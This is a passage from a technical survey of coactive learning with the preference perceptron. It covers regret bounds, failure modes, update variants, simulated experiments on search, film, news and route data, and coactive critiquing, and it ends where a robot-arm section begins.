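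After the last round, the preference perceptron's weights are exactly 2√T times w*. It has therefore recovered the direction of the utility function, yet it has incurred the greatest regret that the theorem allows. For the film service, it incurred no further regret after round 3, even though it had learned the wrong utility function.

All of this depends on every round adding a new dimension. With T features and a vector w* of fixed length, each feature's weight shrinks as T grows, but the system has to get each one wrong once to learn its sign. If there are only 100 features and the same contexts recur, the entries of w* can be ±0.1. The perceptron then loses 0.2 the first time each feature appears and answers correctly after that, so its total regret is 20 whether the service runs for 100 rounds or a million.

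The lower bound therefore does not rule out much faster learning when d is fixed. For a related setting in which the user returns the best object, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) lists algorithms whose cumulative regret grows like d log T or stops growing.

### Where the guarantee fails

If a system can't compute the argmax exactly, the inequality w_t · Δ_t ≤ 0 is no longer guaranteed. Suppose the film service has the weights (0.6, 0.3), which favour B, but an incomplete search misses B and proposes A. The customer returns B. The perceptron then changes the weights, even though they already ranked B above A and the error was in the search. Repeated updates of this kind can reinforce one another, and the weights can grow in proportion to T instead of √T.

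Raman, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Learning to Diversify from Implicit Feedback*, worked out what this costs for a news reader that avoids repetition. In one version of their model, the first article on a topic adds 1 to a feature, the second adds 0.41 and the third 0.32. Sorting no longer finds the best selection. A greedy search, which adds whichever article helps most at each step, reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best score, or about 63%. If the search always reaches at least a fraction 1/(1 + β) of the best score, their bound on average regret contains an extra term

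√(2β) R‖w*‖/α

that doesn't shrink as T grows. For the greedy search β is at most about 0.58 (the paper prints 1/(e + 1), apparently a misprint for 1/(e − 1)), and the extra term is about 1.08R‖w*‖/α. No round can cost more than 2R‖w*‖, so in this worst case the bound is vacuous for any α below about 0.54. Because of the square root, even a search that always comes within 2% of the best score adds 0.2R‖w*‖/α.

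This is probably too pessimistic. In simulations by Raman and colleagues, users had five separate interests and the system used the greedy search. The top five articles covered barely more than one interest at the start and more than three, on average, after about 30 rounds. However, the feedback in these simulations was ideal, with α = 1.

Goetschalckx and colleagues avoided the problem for route planning and similar tasks by restoring the missing inequality. From the expert's sequence of small changes, their system learns from the last version that the system still scores below its own proposal. Such a version always exists because they assume that no single change available to the expert would raise the proposal's score. The resulting guarantee is weaker, since it limits the expert's effort rather than the regret.

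A wrong feature map can cause a loss that never shrinks. Suppose two films have identical features, but one is worth 0.5 to the customer and the other 0.7. The service always proposes the worse one, and the customer always returns the better one. The two feature vectors cancel in the update, so the weights never change, and the service loses 0.2 every round. More generally, if the best linear function is off by up to ε on the utility of an object, it can be off by 2ε on each improvement, and the bound on average regret rises by 2ε/α. For the two films, the best linear function assigns 0.6 to both, so ε is 0.1. With α = 1, the bound rises by 0.2, which equals the service's loss per round.

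Shivaswamy and Joachims saw the effect in a test on Yahoo search data. Their simulated users followed human relevance ratings that no linear function fits perfectly, and the average regret settled above zero.

The proof also assumes one fixed w*. If the user's weights change over time, the improvements no longer add up to an inner product with a single vector. The same calculation then adds a term to the average regret bound, at most 2R/α times the average distance between the user's current weights and any fixed comparison vector. A small drift does little harm, but a reversal of taste can take a long time to unlearn because the perceptron never discounts old feedback. After 10,000 updates, the learned weights may have length 200R. Each update moves them by at most 2R, so bringing them back to zero would take at least 100 corrections. Bärmann and colleagues extend their own algorithms to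 objectives that change over time.

Persistent slack is the limitation most likely to matter with real users. The bound divides the total slack by T, so the effect of careless feedback in a few rounds fades as T grows, but slack of the same size in every round adds the same amount to the bound however large T is. Suppose the customer in the film example never discovers B. In round 1 the customer replaces A with C, and from then on the service proposes C, the customer accepts it, and the service loses 0.24 per round. With α = 1, the slack is also 0.24 in every round, so the bound allows for this continuing loss.

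Clicks can produce this kind of slack because users who trust the top result tend to leave it alone even when it isn't the best. *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation*, presented at ICML in 2013, reports that existing coactive algorithms can become unstable and ineffective when feedback is significantly biased and noisy.

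## Other update rules and the tests on search and film data, 2012–2015

The preference perceptron adds the feature difference between the returned and the proposed object to its weights, but other online algorithms can use this difference in other ways. In the 2015 journal version, Shivaswamy and Joachims give a general method for adapting such algorithms to the coactive setting. They also tested the perceptron and its variants in simulations on search and film data, extending the 2011 preprint's first test on search data.

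### The feature difference as a gradient

In online convex optimization, an algorithm picks a weight vector w_t in each round and then receives the gradient g_t of that round's loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It moves the weights against the gradient. The standard algorithms guarantee that

Σ g_t · (w_t − w) ≤ E_T

for every fixed weight vector w that they could have chosen. E_T grows more slowly than T, typically like √T.

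A coactive system has no gradient, because it never observes how much utility its proposal lost. The recipe uses −Δ_t instead, where Δ_t is again the returned object's features minus the proposed object's. The system still proposes the object with the highest score, so only the update changes. With g_t = −Δ_t and w = w*, the guarantee becomes

Σ w* · Δ_t ≤ E_T + Σ w_t · Δ_t

The left side is the sum of the user's improvements. The last sum is never positive, because the argmax step ensures that w_t · Δ_t ≤ 0. The improvements therefore add up to at most E_T, and the definition of α-informative feedback gives

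average regret ≤ (ξ_1 + … + ξ_T)/(αT) + E_T/(αT)

For gradient descent with the best fixed step size, E_T is 2R‖w*‖√T, which gives exactly the preference perceptron's bound. Choosing that step size normally requires knowing T and ‖w*‖, but the preference perceptron needs neither because its step size doesn't affect what it proposes.

Shivaswamy and Joachims trace the idea to a 1973 result by Polyak and Tsypkin, which showed that descent algorithms don't need the true gradient, only a vector whose inner product with it is positive on average. The first update in the film example shows how weak this requirement is. The weight on action moved the wrong way, from 0 to −1, but the inner product of the whole change with the true weights w* was 0.12, the customer's gain in utility, so the step still pointed partly towards w*.

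This argument depends on the argmax step. In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) started with a loss of 1 whenever the proposed object differs from the returned one. They replaced this loss with the linear function 1 − w · Δ_t, and a gradient step on that function gives the perceptron's update. However, their general regret bound becomes vacuous for this loss, so they used the original coactive proof instead.

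### Updating in batches

A busy service may receive feedback too fast to update its weights after every round. The batch version keeps the same weights for k rounds, then adds all k feature differences at once. Its bound on average regret, apart from the slack, is

2R‖w*‖√k/(α√T)

The factor √k comes from the bound on the length of the weights. All k proposals in a batch maximize the score under the same weights, so the sum of their differences has an inner product of at most zero with those weights. But the sum can be k times as long as a single difference, so each batch can add as much as 4R²k² to the squared length of the weights. After T/k batches, the squared length is at most 4R²kT.

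The bound on average regret shrinks as 1/√T, so an extra factor of √k in the bound means k times as many rounds for the same guarantee. With α = 0.5 and R = ‖w*‖ = 1, guaranteeing an average regret of at most 0.1 takes 1,600 rounds with individual updates and 16,000 with batches of ten.

### Multiplying the weights

The exponentiated preference perceptron multiplies each weight by a factor. It starts with every weight at 1/d and updates weight i by

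w_i ← w_i · exp(η Δ_i)/Z

Here Δ_i is the difference in feature i, η is the step size, and Z rescales the weights to sum to 1. The method also requires the true weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. To represent a negative weight, the designer adds a second copy of each feature with its sign reversed.

If no feature value exceeds S in size and η = 1/(2S√T), the average regret apart from the slack is at most

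2S log d/(α√T) + S/(2α√T)

The theorem in the journal article has log m where its proof has log N, with N being the number of features, written d here. The proof also assumes that no feature differs by more than S between two objects. This is true if features lie between 0 and S, but features between −S and S can differ by up to 2S, which raises the last term to 2S/(α√T).

The logarithm makes this method attractive when there are many features and few matter. Suppose there are 10,000 features between −1 and 1, and the user cares about only one. R can then be as large as 100, so the preference perceptron's bound is 200/(α√T), while the exponentiated version's is about 20/(α√T). If the user cares equally about all 10,000, each true weight is 0.0001 and ‖w*‖ is 0.01. The perceptron's bound then falls to 2/(α√T), while the exponentiated version's stays at about 20/(α√T).

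### Losses that punish large mistakes

Average regret is the same for a service that loses 0.1 in every round and one that loses 1 in every tenth round and nothing in the others. Squaring the losses gives large mistakes more weight, and the averages become 0.01 and 0.1. Shivaswamy and Joachims covered such cases in 2012 with the convex preference perceptron, which allows any convex loss that never decreases as the utility gap widens and whose slope never exceeds a constant G.

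The update takes shrinking steps:

w_t + Δ_t/√t

If the result lies outside a fixed region that is known to contain w*, the algorithm moves it to the nearest point inside. With strictly α-informative feedback, the average loss exceeds its minimum by at most

(G/α) · (D²/(2√T) + D²/T + 4R²/√T)

where D is the diameter of the region. (The paper prints D, but the proof needs D².) The bound also contains a slack term that counts only positive slack, so unusually good feedback in one round can't offset poor feedback in another.

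The system doesn't need to know the loss function, because the update doesn't use it. But the theorem adds little to what the preference perceptron already guarantees. The slope never exceeds G, so a round's excess loss is at most G times its utility gap. Multiplying the perceptron's own bound by G therefore gives a bound for all the same losses, with smaller constants. Shivaswamy and Joachims leave open whether an algorithm that knew the loss function could do better.

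### The second-order method

A faster rate is possible if the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola. In 2012, Shivaswamy and Joachims had conjectured that average regret could then shrink like log T/T, and the 2015 article proves it for the second-order preference perceptron. The algorithm adapts a 2007 method by Hazan, Agarwal and Kale. Along with the weights it keeps a d × d matrix:

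A_t = A_{t−1} + γ Δ_t Δ_tᵀ

w_t + A_t⁻¹ Δ_t

The matrix A_t starts as a small multiple of the identity, and γ is the curvature of the loss divided by G. Each entry of Δ_t Δ_tᵀ is the product of two entries of Δ_t, so A_t records which combinations of features have already received feedback. Multiplying by its inverse makes steps shorter in those directions than in others. If the film service has received a hundred rounds of feedback about humour and none about action, the next update changes the humour weight only a little and the action weight much more.

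When the slack is zero, the main term of the bound is proportional to d log T/T, where d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. The factor d is a serious drawback because, with 700 features and every other constant set to 1, the term doesn't fall below 1/√T until nearly 180 million rounds.

The method is also slower to run. A standard formula updates the inverse matrix in about d² operations, but projecting the weights back into their region takes about d³. For 700 features, that is about 343 million operations per round, compared with a few hundred for the perceptron's update. Sakaue removed the projection step in a 2026 algorithm for a related setting where the user returns the best object.

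### The data and the simulated users

The search data came from Yahoo. *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* (Chapelle and Chang, 2011) describes two datasets that the company had used internally to train its search ranking, and reports that together they contain 36,000 queries, 883,000 documents and 700 features. In the data that Shivaswamy and Joachims used, each document has a human relevance rating from 0 to 4 for its query.

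They fit a linear function of the features to these ratings and used its weights as w*. A ranking's utility was the sum of its top five documents' scores, with less weight on lower places, so the argmax step only required sorting. They ran each test with 20 random orderings of the queries and averaged the results. The spread across orderings shows how much the order of the queries affects the results, but not how much using different queries would.

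The film tests used MovieLens, a collection of a million ratings from 1 to 5 by 6,040 people. The films' features came from the ratings of half of these people, and the other 3,020 served as test users. Each test user's true weights were fitted to that person's own ratings, and the weights then gave utilities for films the person hadn't rated. This is a sensible test of recommendation to newcomers, because the test users' ratings played no part in producing the features.

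No person took part in any round. A program played the user, in one of five ways:

| Data | Type of feedback | What the simulated user returned |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Strict | Read down to the first five documents that would close a fraction α of the gap if moved to the top |
| Search | Noisy | Read the top 10 or 25 and moved the five with the highest human ratings to the top |
| Films | Strict | The worst film that still closed a fraction α of the gap |
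| Films | Noisy, "better" | A film with the lowest rating above that of the proposed film |
| Films | Noisy, "best" | A film with the highest rating still available |

The strict users gave feedback based on w*, so it satisfied the theory's assumptions by construction. The noisy users based theirs on ratings, which no linear function fits perfectly. For unrated films, the program rounded the estimated utility to a whole rating.

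Even the noisy simulated search user was far more diligent than the students in the Cornell study, picking five documents in every round without any special trust in the top result. The simulations therefore tested how well the algorithms use good feedback, but not how good a real searcher's feedback would be.

In the film test, both the proposed and the returned film left the catalogue after each round. In the 2012 version each user received 1,500 recommendations, enough to remove up to 3,000 of about 3,900 films. Regret is the gap in value between the proposed film and the best one still available, so it may have fallen partly because the remaining films differed less. The algorithms also ended up choosing from different catalogues, which makes their later regrets hard to compare.

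### Feedback strength and noise

With strict feedback, the preference perceptron's average regret fell substantially within tens or hundreds of rounds. Shivaswamy and Joachims compared feedback strengths of α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Stronger feedback gave lower regret, as expected, but regret at α = 0.1 and α = 1 differed by much less than the factor of ten in the bound.

The reason is that α sets only a minimum. The search user who had to close a tenth of the gap could easily close most of it with the first five suitable documents. The film user returned the worst film that met the requirement, so the feedback stayed closer to the minimum and α made a bigger difference.

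In another test, the user sometimes gave bad feedback by returning one of five randomly generated objects, but returned good objects often enough to close half the gap on average. Regret still went to zero, and after many rounds it was about the same as with consistent feedback at α = 0.5.

Persistent noise did more damage and kept regret on the search data above zero. Regret was slightly higher when the user inspected 25 documents rather than 10, although one might expect a more thorough user to give better feedback.

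Shivaswamy and Joachims blame noise in the relevance ratings. Suppose the system has learned to rank roughly by the linear function, and a document in 20th place has a rating of 4. It may be a good document, but its low position suggests that its rating is higher than the linear function would predict. A user who searches 25 documents for the highest ratings finds more documents like this, and moving them to the top pulls the weights away from w*.

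This explanation assumes that the linear function is correct and the ratings are a noisy version of it. If the ratings describe what users want and the linear function is too simple, the deeper search may have helped. The 2011 preprint also measured regret by the ratings, but only for a depth of 25, so it doesn't show whether the deeper search helped.

### Batch size and multiplicative updates

Updating in batches slowed learning much less than the bound allows. Shivaswamy and Joachims tried updates every 1, 10, 20 and 50 rounds. The algorithm learned faster with smaller batches, but the slowdown from batches of k rounds was well below the bound's factor of √k, which is about 7 for k = 50. The bound assumes that all the feature differences in a batch point in the same direction, which is unlikely when the queries differ.

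The exponentiated version had slightly lower regret than the preference perceptron in early rounds and about the same later on. Shivaswamy and Joachims got this result using larger steps at the start, η_t = 1/(2S√t), for which they had no guarantee. They did so because the two methods behaved almost identically with the theorem's step size, which is tiny when T is large and makes the multiplicative updates nearly additive. The true weights came from an ordinary least-squares fit, which usually gives nearly every feature some weight, so the test probably didn't include the sparse case, where the exponentiated version should do best.

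### Comparison with a ranking SVM

A ranking SVM (support vector machine) also learns weights from pairs of better and worse rankings. It stores all past pairs and looks for weights that score the better ranking in each pair above the worse one by a wide margin, with a penalty for the pairs it gets wrong. Joachims introduced it for click data in 2002.

In the simulations, the SVM proposed a ranking or film in each round, received feedback on it, and added the pair to its training set. With strict feedback, the preference perceptron had much lower regret than the SVM on films and about the same on search. With noisy feedback, it had significantly lower regret over most of the range on both datasets.

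Retraining the SVM after every round would have taken too long, so Shivaswamy and Joachims retrained it whenever the training set had grown by 10%. After 10,000 rounds, the SVM's model could be 1,000 rounds old. They acknowledged in the preprint that more frequent training might improve the SVM. The perceptron and the SVM also learned from different pairs, because each received feedback on its own proposals.

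The difference in computing time is clearer. For one ordering of the search data, the perceptron took about 20 minutes and the SVM about 20 hours. The two earlier papers report about 30 minutes for the perceptron, and the preprint attributes most of that to inefficient reading and writing of data. The difference was much smaller on the film data, where the perceptron took about 125 seconds per user and the SVM about 260. Much of the SVM's time went into choosing its penalty setting by repeatedly training on parts of the data, a step the perceptron doesn't need.

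### Comparison with dueling bandits

In each round, the dueling bandit algorithm, from a 2009 paper by Yue and Joachims, tries a slight change to its weights in a random direction. It interleaves the ranking from the new weights with the ranking from the old ones. If the user's feedback favours the new ranking, the algorithm moves its weights a small step in that direction. Otherwise it keeps the old weights.

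On the search data, with both strict and noisy feedback, the preference perceptron needed fewer than 100 rounds to match the regret that the dueling bandit reached after about 28,000. Shivaswamy and Joachims gave the dueling bandit an advantage by trying 25 combinations of its two settings and reporting the best result.

Most of this difference probably comes from how much each algorithm learned in a round. The simulated user reordered the interleaved list as carefully as in the other tests, but the dueling bandit used the result only to decide which of the two rankings had won, while the perceptron used the whole feature difference. With 700 features, a random unit vector typically has an inner product of only about 0.04 with any given unit vector, so even a successful step by the dueling bandit made little progress.

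In the film test, the dueling bandit again did much worse, but it had a harder problem because the user only told it which of two films was better and never suggested a third. These tests are good evidence that an improved object is far more useful than a single comparison, but weaker evidence about which algorithm makes better use of the same information.

Later research also suggests that this baseline was easy to beat. *Efficient Exploration of Gradient Space for Online Learning to Rank* (2018) attributes the baseline's slow learning to the single random direction it tries per round. According to *To Model or to Intervene* (2019), the baseline can't match methods trained on labelled data, even under ideal conditions and after very many rounds.

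### Logarithmic regret in the simulations

To test the second-order method, Shivaswamy and Joachims used the loss (θ − M)², where θ is the proposal's utility minus the best object's, and M is the largest possible utility. With strict feedback, the method did much better than the convex preference perceptron on both datasets. This advantage appeared within a few tens of thousands of rounds, far fewer than the 180 million estimated from the bounds. The second-order method's cumulative regret under this loss grew in proportion to log T, as the theorem predicts.

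They set γ to 1 instead of calculating it from the loss. A wide range of values worked well on search and a narrower range on films. The best value they tried was 1. With noisy feedback, the advantage disappeared on search and shrank on films, because persistent slack dominates the regret of both methods.

The unsquared cumulative utility regret also seemed to grow like log T. Shivaswamy and Joachims called this "purely an empirical result", since their theorem covers only strongly convex losses and unsquared regret uses a linear loss.

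Their choice of loss makes the result less surprising, though. θ is never positive, so a round's regret under the squared loss is

(θ − M)² − M² = θ² + 2M|θ|

This is at least 2M times the plain regret, |θ|, so if cumulative regret under the squared loss grows no faster than log T, neither does cumulative plain regret. The theorem therefore covers plain regret, provided M is large enough for the loss to meet the theorem's conditions. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) later proved a d log T bound on cumulative plain regret directly, for users who always return the best object.

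## Biased clicks, local edits and missing features, 2012–2017

The simulated searcher in these tests read the top ten results with equal care, and the system could find its highest-scoring ranking by sorting. Real searchers read from the top and often stop early. Some kinds of object are too complex for the system to find the highest-scoring one exactly, and some preferences depend on features the designer never thought of. Between 2012 and 2017, researchers at Cornell, Oregon State University and the University of Trento adapted the preference perceptron to each of these problems.

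### Clicks that depend on the order on the screen

A click on a lower result moves it up the ranking, but a click on the top result changes nothing because that result is already first. So once a ranking is correct, only mistaken clicks can still change the weights.

Suppose results A and B compete for the top place, and the ranking with A on top is better by g. When B is on top, a user clicks on A alone with probability p, and the update raises A's score relative to B's by one step. When A is on top, a user clicks on B alone with probability q, and the update undoes that step. If nothing else affects the two scores, A never leads by more than one step. In the long run, the system shows the wrong order in a fraction q/(p + q) of rounds.

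The few clicks on the top two links in the Cornell eye-tracking study suggest that q is about 1/20 and p about 2/7. At those values, the order is wrong about 15% of the time, however long the system runs. Even fairly careful users can therefore keep the perceptron from settling. If trust in the top result lowers p to q, the order is no better than chance.

The regret bound is consistent with this. With B on top, users close a fraction p of the gap on average, so α = p. With A on top, there is no gap to close, and users' mistakes cause an average slack of qg. Averaging the slack over all rounds and dividing by α gives qg/(p + q), which equals the loss per round.

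A mistaken click can have a larger effect in a full ranking. A stray click on the ninth result moves it to the top, and the update changes the weights for every other query that shares the affected features.

### Swapping neighbours at random

In *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation*, Raman, Joachims, Shivaswamy and Schnabel showed users a slightly perturbed version of the system's top-scoring ranking instead of the ranking itself.

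An obvious way to perturb a ranking is to swap neighbouring results at random. Radlinski and Joachims had developed this idea as FairPairs in their 2006 paper *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*. On average, half the results keep their original place, and none moves by more than one place. For two neighbouring results A and B, FairPairs compares how often users click on A when it is directly below B with how often they click on B when it is directly below A. Position bias affects both counts in the same way, so it cancels out. The method counts clicks on the lower result because users are more likely to have looked at the result just above a click than at the one just below it.

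Because of the swaps, A sometimes appears as the lower result even when the system already ranks it first, so a correct preference for A can still update the perceptron's weights. If each order appears half the time, A's lead grows by (p − q)/2 steps per round on average. With the numbers above, the lead is about 12 steps after 100 rounds, and a stray click no longer reverses the order.

The user sees the swapped ranking, so for a single pair the worse result is now on top half the time instead of 15%. Swapping less often doesn't solve this, because A's lead grows only if the probability of a swap exceeds q/(p + q), which is the same 15%. Swapping can therefore help only in longer rankings, where a stable order keeps really bad results away from the top and the loss from a swap depends only on the difference between two neighbours. With the usual logarithmic discount, swapping the first two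 results lowers the ranking's score by 0.37 times their difference in relevance, while swapping the ninth and tenth lowers it by 0.01 times theirs.

Swaps also break the inequality behind the original regret proof. The displayed ranking no longer has the highest score, so w_t · Δ_t is positive when a user undoes a swap. If these products average at most Ω per round, the squared length of the weights is at most (4R² + 2Ω)T, and the bound on average regret, apart from the slack, becomes

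√(4R² + 2Ω) ‖w*‖/(α√T)

As A's lead grows, undoing a swap adds more to Ω. To keep Ω bounded, the system would have to swap a pair less often the more confident it is about the order.

The 2013 paper proves bounds on its algorithm's average regret and reports that the algorithm substantially outperformed existing methods on benchmarks and in a study with users of a live search engine. The live study is the more important evidence because a coactive algorithm learned from people as they searched. The earlier click study only checked afterward whether recorded clicks implied better rankings.

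Swapping neighbours can't help with a good document in 200th place that nobody reads, but it does show that the display can matter as much as the update rule. Joachims (2014), in *Learning from Rational Behavior*, argued more generally that designing an interactive learning system includes designing the interaction, based on a model of how users behave.

### Diverse rankings built greedily

Sorting by score treats each document separately. If a reader of a news service likes articles about the European debt crisis, sorting may fill the top five places with them, even though the reader wants only one. Raman and colleagues' 2012 system therefore computes features for the whole selection. It can add up the documents' values for a feature, take the square root of that sum, or use only the largest value. If it uses the largest value, a second article that only repeats the same terms adds nothing.

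Utility is still linear in the weights, so the perceptron's update stays the same. Articles that the reader opens move to the top of the returned ranking, as in web search. The only change is that greedy search replaces the argmax, which adds a term to the regret bound that never shrinks. The returned ranking can now score higher than the proposed one under the system's own weights, by an amount that can grow with the length of the weight vector. The longer the vector already is, the faster its squared length can grow.

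The greedy search is certain to reach 1 − 1/e of the best score only if no weight is negative, but the algorithm as printed in the workshop paper has no step to ensure this. The perceptron subtracts features, so it can easily produce negative weights. A negative weight reverses the diminishing returns, so each further article on an unwanted topic does less harm than the one before.

The experiments again used simulated readers. Raman and colleagues gave each one five topics from a collection of over 800,000 news documents and offered 1,000 new documents per round. With the largest-value features, the number of documents a reader typically had to go through to cover all five topics fell from over 100 to under 20 within 20 rounds. The same drop took about 100 rounds with summed features. Weaker feedback did little harm at first, and performance at α = 0.6 was close to that at α = 1.

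In another test the system didn't know how much variety the reader wanted. The table gives the average regret over 100 rounds.

| Features used by the system | Reader who wants only relevance | Reader who wants variety |
|---|---|---|
| None (random ranking) | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Sum | 0.137 | 0.447 |
| Largest value | 0.169 | 0.274 |
| Both | 0.158 | 0.310 |

Choosing the wrong features gives much worse results for the reader who wants variety. Giving the system both kinds makes results only slightly worse for either reader than the right kind alone would, because the perceptron learns which to rely on.

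Raman and colleagues also compared the perceptron with a support vector machine that had received the correct topics of every document for 50 rounds. Over the next 100 rounds, the perceptron's regret was nearly 25% lower without noise. The support vector machine stopped learning after round 50 while the perceptron continued to receive feedback, so the comparison is stronger evidence of the value of continued learning than of a difference between the algorithms. Training took about 1,000 seconds for the support vector machine and 0.1 seconds per round for the perceptron.

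### Users who each act for themselves

A news reader who wants variety has several interests, whereas each customer of an online store has only one. Suppose 60% of the customers who search a store for "running shoes" want road shoes and 40% want trail shoes, and the store lists a pair of road shoes first and a pair of trail shoes second. A customer scrolls down to a slightly nicer pair of road shoes and buys it. If the store moves that pair to the top, the trail shoes drop out of the first two places.

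The change might be worth 0.1 to this customer. But if the trail shoes were worth 1 to each of the other 40%, the average utility over all customers falls by at least 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34. Accurate feedback from one person can therefore make a system worse for its users as a whole.

In *Learning Socially Optimal Information Systems from Egoistic Users*, Raman and Joachims (2013) proposed two algorithms for learning from such users. They measured *social regret*, which compares the displayed set with the one that has the highest expected utility over the whole population, and proved upper bounds on it for a class of utilities with diminishing returns. They reported that the algorithms were effective and robust in tests on diversifying search results.

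Social regret can be low even when some groups get nothing they want. If the store had only one place to fill and both groups valued their shoes equally, road shoes would have the higher average utility. Always showing them would give zero social regret, but 40% of the customers would never see what they wanted.

### Counting the expert's edits

In route planning, neither the system nor the user can be sure of finding the best route, since a round trip through 20 points has about 60 quadrillion possibilities. An experienced planner can still shorten a proposed route by replacing two of its legs with two others. Goetschalckx and colleagues measure the work left to the expert as a cost C_t, the number of edits the expert makes in round t. The expert continues as long as an edit improves utility by at least ε.

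If the expert makes no mistakes, the preference perceptron satisfies

average cost ≤ 2R‖w*‖/(ε√T)

They also propose a *cost-sensitive perceptron*, which multiplies the update by C_t, so that a route needing ten edits changes the weights ten times as much as the same feature difference reached with one edit. Its bound is

average cost ≤ 4R²‖w*‖²/(ε²T)

With R = ‖w*‖ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limits the total to 400 edits, however many routes the system proposes.

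The second bound shrinks much faster because of how the bounds were analyzed. Goetschalckx and colleagues take the difference as a sign that using the cost can help, but the plain perceptron changes its weights only in rounds with at least one edit, so the earlier argument that limits the number of corrections also limits the total number of edits, again to 400. The cost-sensitive version still has a somewhat stronger guarantee, because its bound also holds for the sum of the squared costs, which gives more weight to rounds with many edits.

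Both bounds count edits only up to the version that the system learns from. Goetschalckx and colleagues acknowledge that the expert may keep editing after that, so the real effort can be higher. The bounds still limit the number of rounds in which the expert has anything to correct.

Goetschalckx and colleagues also tested *passive-aggressive* updates, which change the weights by the smallest amount that makes the returned object score a fixed margin above the proposed one. Every update therefore corrects the latest mistake, but it can overshoot. In the earlier example with films A, B and C, a margin of 1 gives the weights (1.19, −0.16) after the customer replaces C with B in round 2. B now scores above C, but A, the customer's least favourite film, scores highest. If the customer keeps returning B, the service proposes A, then C, and then B. Even without noise, total regret is 1.20, compared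 with 0.84 for the perceptron.

The experiments used four tasks with simulated experts. In the noisy versions of the three routing tasks, the expert's utility included features that weren't available to the system.

| Task | The expert's edits | Result without hidden features | Result with hidden features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path with 5,040 alternatives | Reorder three moves in a row | Cost-sensitive perceptron best | Cost-sensitive perceptron best |
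| Round trip through 20 points | Replace two legs | Cost-sensitive perceptron best | Cost-sensitive perceptron best |
| Four salespeople, 40 points | Replace two legs | Cost-sensitive perceptron worst | Cost-sensitive perceptron best |
| Ranking Yahoo search results | Swap neighbours whose ratings differ by 2 or more | Plain perceptron best, on noisy human ratings | Not tested |

The cost-sensitive version has trouble when the first few proposals are very poor. These proposals need many edits and so cause huge updates. Later updates are much smaller and take a long time to correct them. Goetschalckx and colleagues tested this explanation on the Yahoo data by limiting the expert to a random number of edits between 5 and 15 per query. The cost-sensitive perceptron then did almost as well as the plain one. How best to use the cost remained an open question. The passive-aggressive methods did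 worst overall. Goetschalckx and colleagues attribute this to noise, since each update fully corrects for the latest feedback even when that feedback is wrong.

Effort is easier to observe than utility, but it can be zero when regret is high. An expert who only replaces two legs at a time will accept any route that such an edit can't improve by at least ε, even if a completely different route is much shorter. Conversely, in the path task, the expert's edits differed from the moves that the system's search considered, so the expert would have found something to correct even if the system had known the true weights.

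### Asking the user why

Goetschalckx and colleagues treated hidden features as a source of noise, but Teso, Dragone and Passerini (2016), in *Coactive Critiquing*, tried to identify them. In one of their examples, a trip planner suggests Central Park, but the user prefers the Museum of Modern Art. The planner may have no feature that explains this choice. If it asks why, the user might reply, "I prefer indoor activities during winter", which the planner can turn into a feature that is 1 for a winter trip with indoor activities and 0 for other trips.

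Listing every combination of season, activity and place in advance would create far too many features and still miss criteria nobody had anticipated. Users may also notice some of their own criteria only when they see a concrete suggestion.

Coactive critiquing adds a test to each round of the preference perceptron. After the user returns an improved object, the system checks whether any set of weights would score the returned object above the proposed one in every round so far. If such weights exist, the system updates as usual. Otherwise it asks the user for a *critique*, the most important reason for the latest change, and adds it as a new feature with weight zero before making the usual update.

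This solves the earlier problem of two films with identical features, one worth 0.5 to the customer and the other 0.7. No weights can rank one above the other, so the service asks why as soon as the customer returns the better film. The customer says it is shorter. The service adds a feature that is 1 for the short film and 0 for the long one, and the update raises its weight to 1. The service proposes the short film from then on, so its total loss stays at 0.2.

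The regret bound gains one term:

average regret ≤ (Σ ξ_t + Σ η_t)/(αT) + 2R‖w*‖/(α√T)

Here η_t is the part of the user's improvement in round t that comes from features the system still lacks. For the two films, it was 0.2 in each round before the critique. It is negative when the missing features count against the returned object. A good critique removes the largest contribution to η_t, but the bound doesn't guarantee that η_t reaches zero.

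Teso and colleagues first tested critiquing on points in a 100 × 100 grid containing 50 rectangles. Each simulated user liked some rectangles and disliked others, and each feature recorded whether a point was inside one of them. The system started with two features. It reached a median loss of zero after 41 rounds and had acquired about 30 features by then. An ordinary coactive learner with all 50 features took 11 rounds, but one with a random 40 of them never reached zero. The critiquing system overtook the 40-feature learner after 18 rounds, when it had only 14 features. Those 14 were more useful than 40 chosen at random, which makes sense because the user names the features that matter most.

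The second test involved planning ten-stage trips through the Trentino region of Italy, using real data on 10 cities and 15 activities. From about round 50, critiquing did as well as an ordinary learner with 60% of the features, although it had acquired only about 20 features and the ordinary learner had about 75. Learners with 60% or more of the features improved faster at the start, though.

Both tests used only simulated users, who could name a relevant feature whenever the system asked and were more likely to name an important one. Teso and colleagues also assumed an interface that translates critiques into features, which is easy for "too expensive" but much harder for "not romantic enough". They counted critiques and improvements separately because there was no accepted way to compare the effort each requires, so the tests don't show whether users would find the extra questions worthwhile.

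User mistakes can also trigger the test for missing features. If a user replaces A with B one day and B with A the next, in the same context, no weights can fit both choices. Adding features doesn't help, because the second choice reverses the sign of every feature difference. The system would then ask for a critique in every later round. Teso and colleagues recognized that noise could cause this but didn't see it in their experiments, where the noise was small. They also tried a method that estimates whether inconsistencies come from noise or from missing features, but it brought no improvement.

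Another way to deal with missing features is to use none. *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (2017) includes algorithms that learn the order of n items from a user who points out a mistake in a complete ranking, such as two neighbours in the wrong order. These algorithms don't assume that preferences are linear, but the order they learn covers only those n items, so the system has no basis for placing a new one.

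Critiquing keeps the ability to generalize, but its guarantee relies on fixed true weights that already cover every feature the user will mention. This assumption holds for a user who always preferred indoor activities in winter but hadn't said so. If seeing the museum created the preference, the true weights have changed, and the bound no longer applies as stated.

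## Teaching a robot arm by improving its trajectories, 2013–2016

In 2013, Joachims and a robotics group at Cornell applied the preference perceptron to robot arms. A person who disliked an arm's planned path could pick a better one from a list or move the arm by hand.

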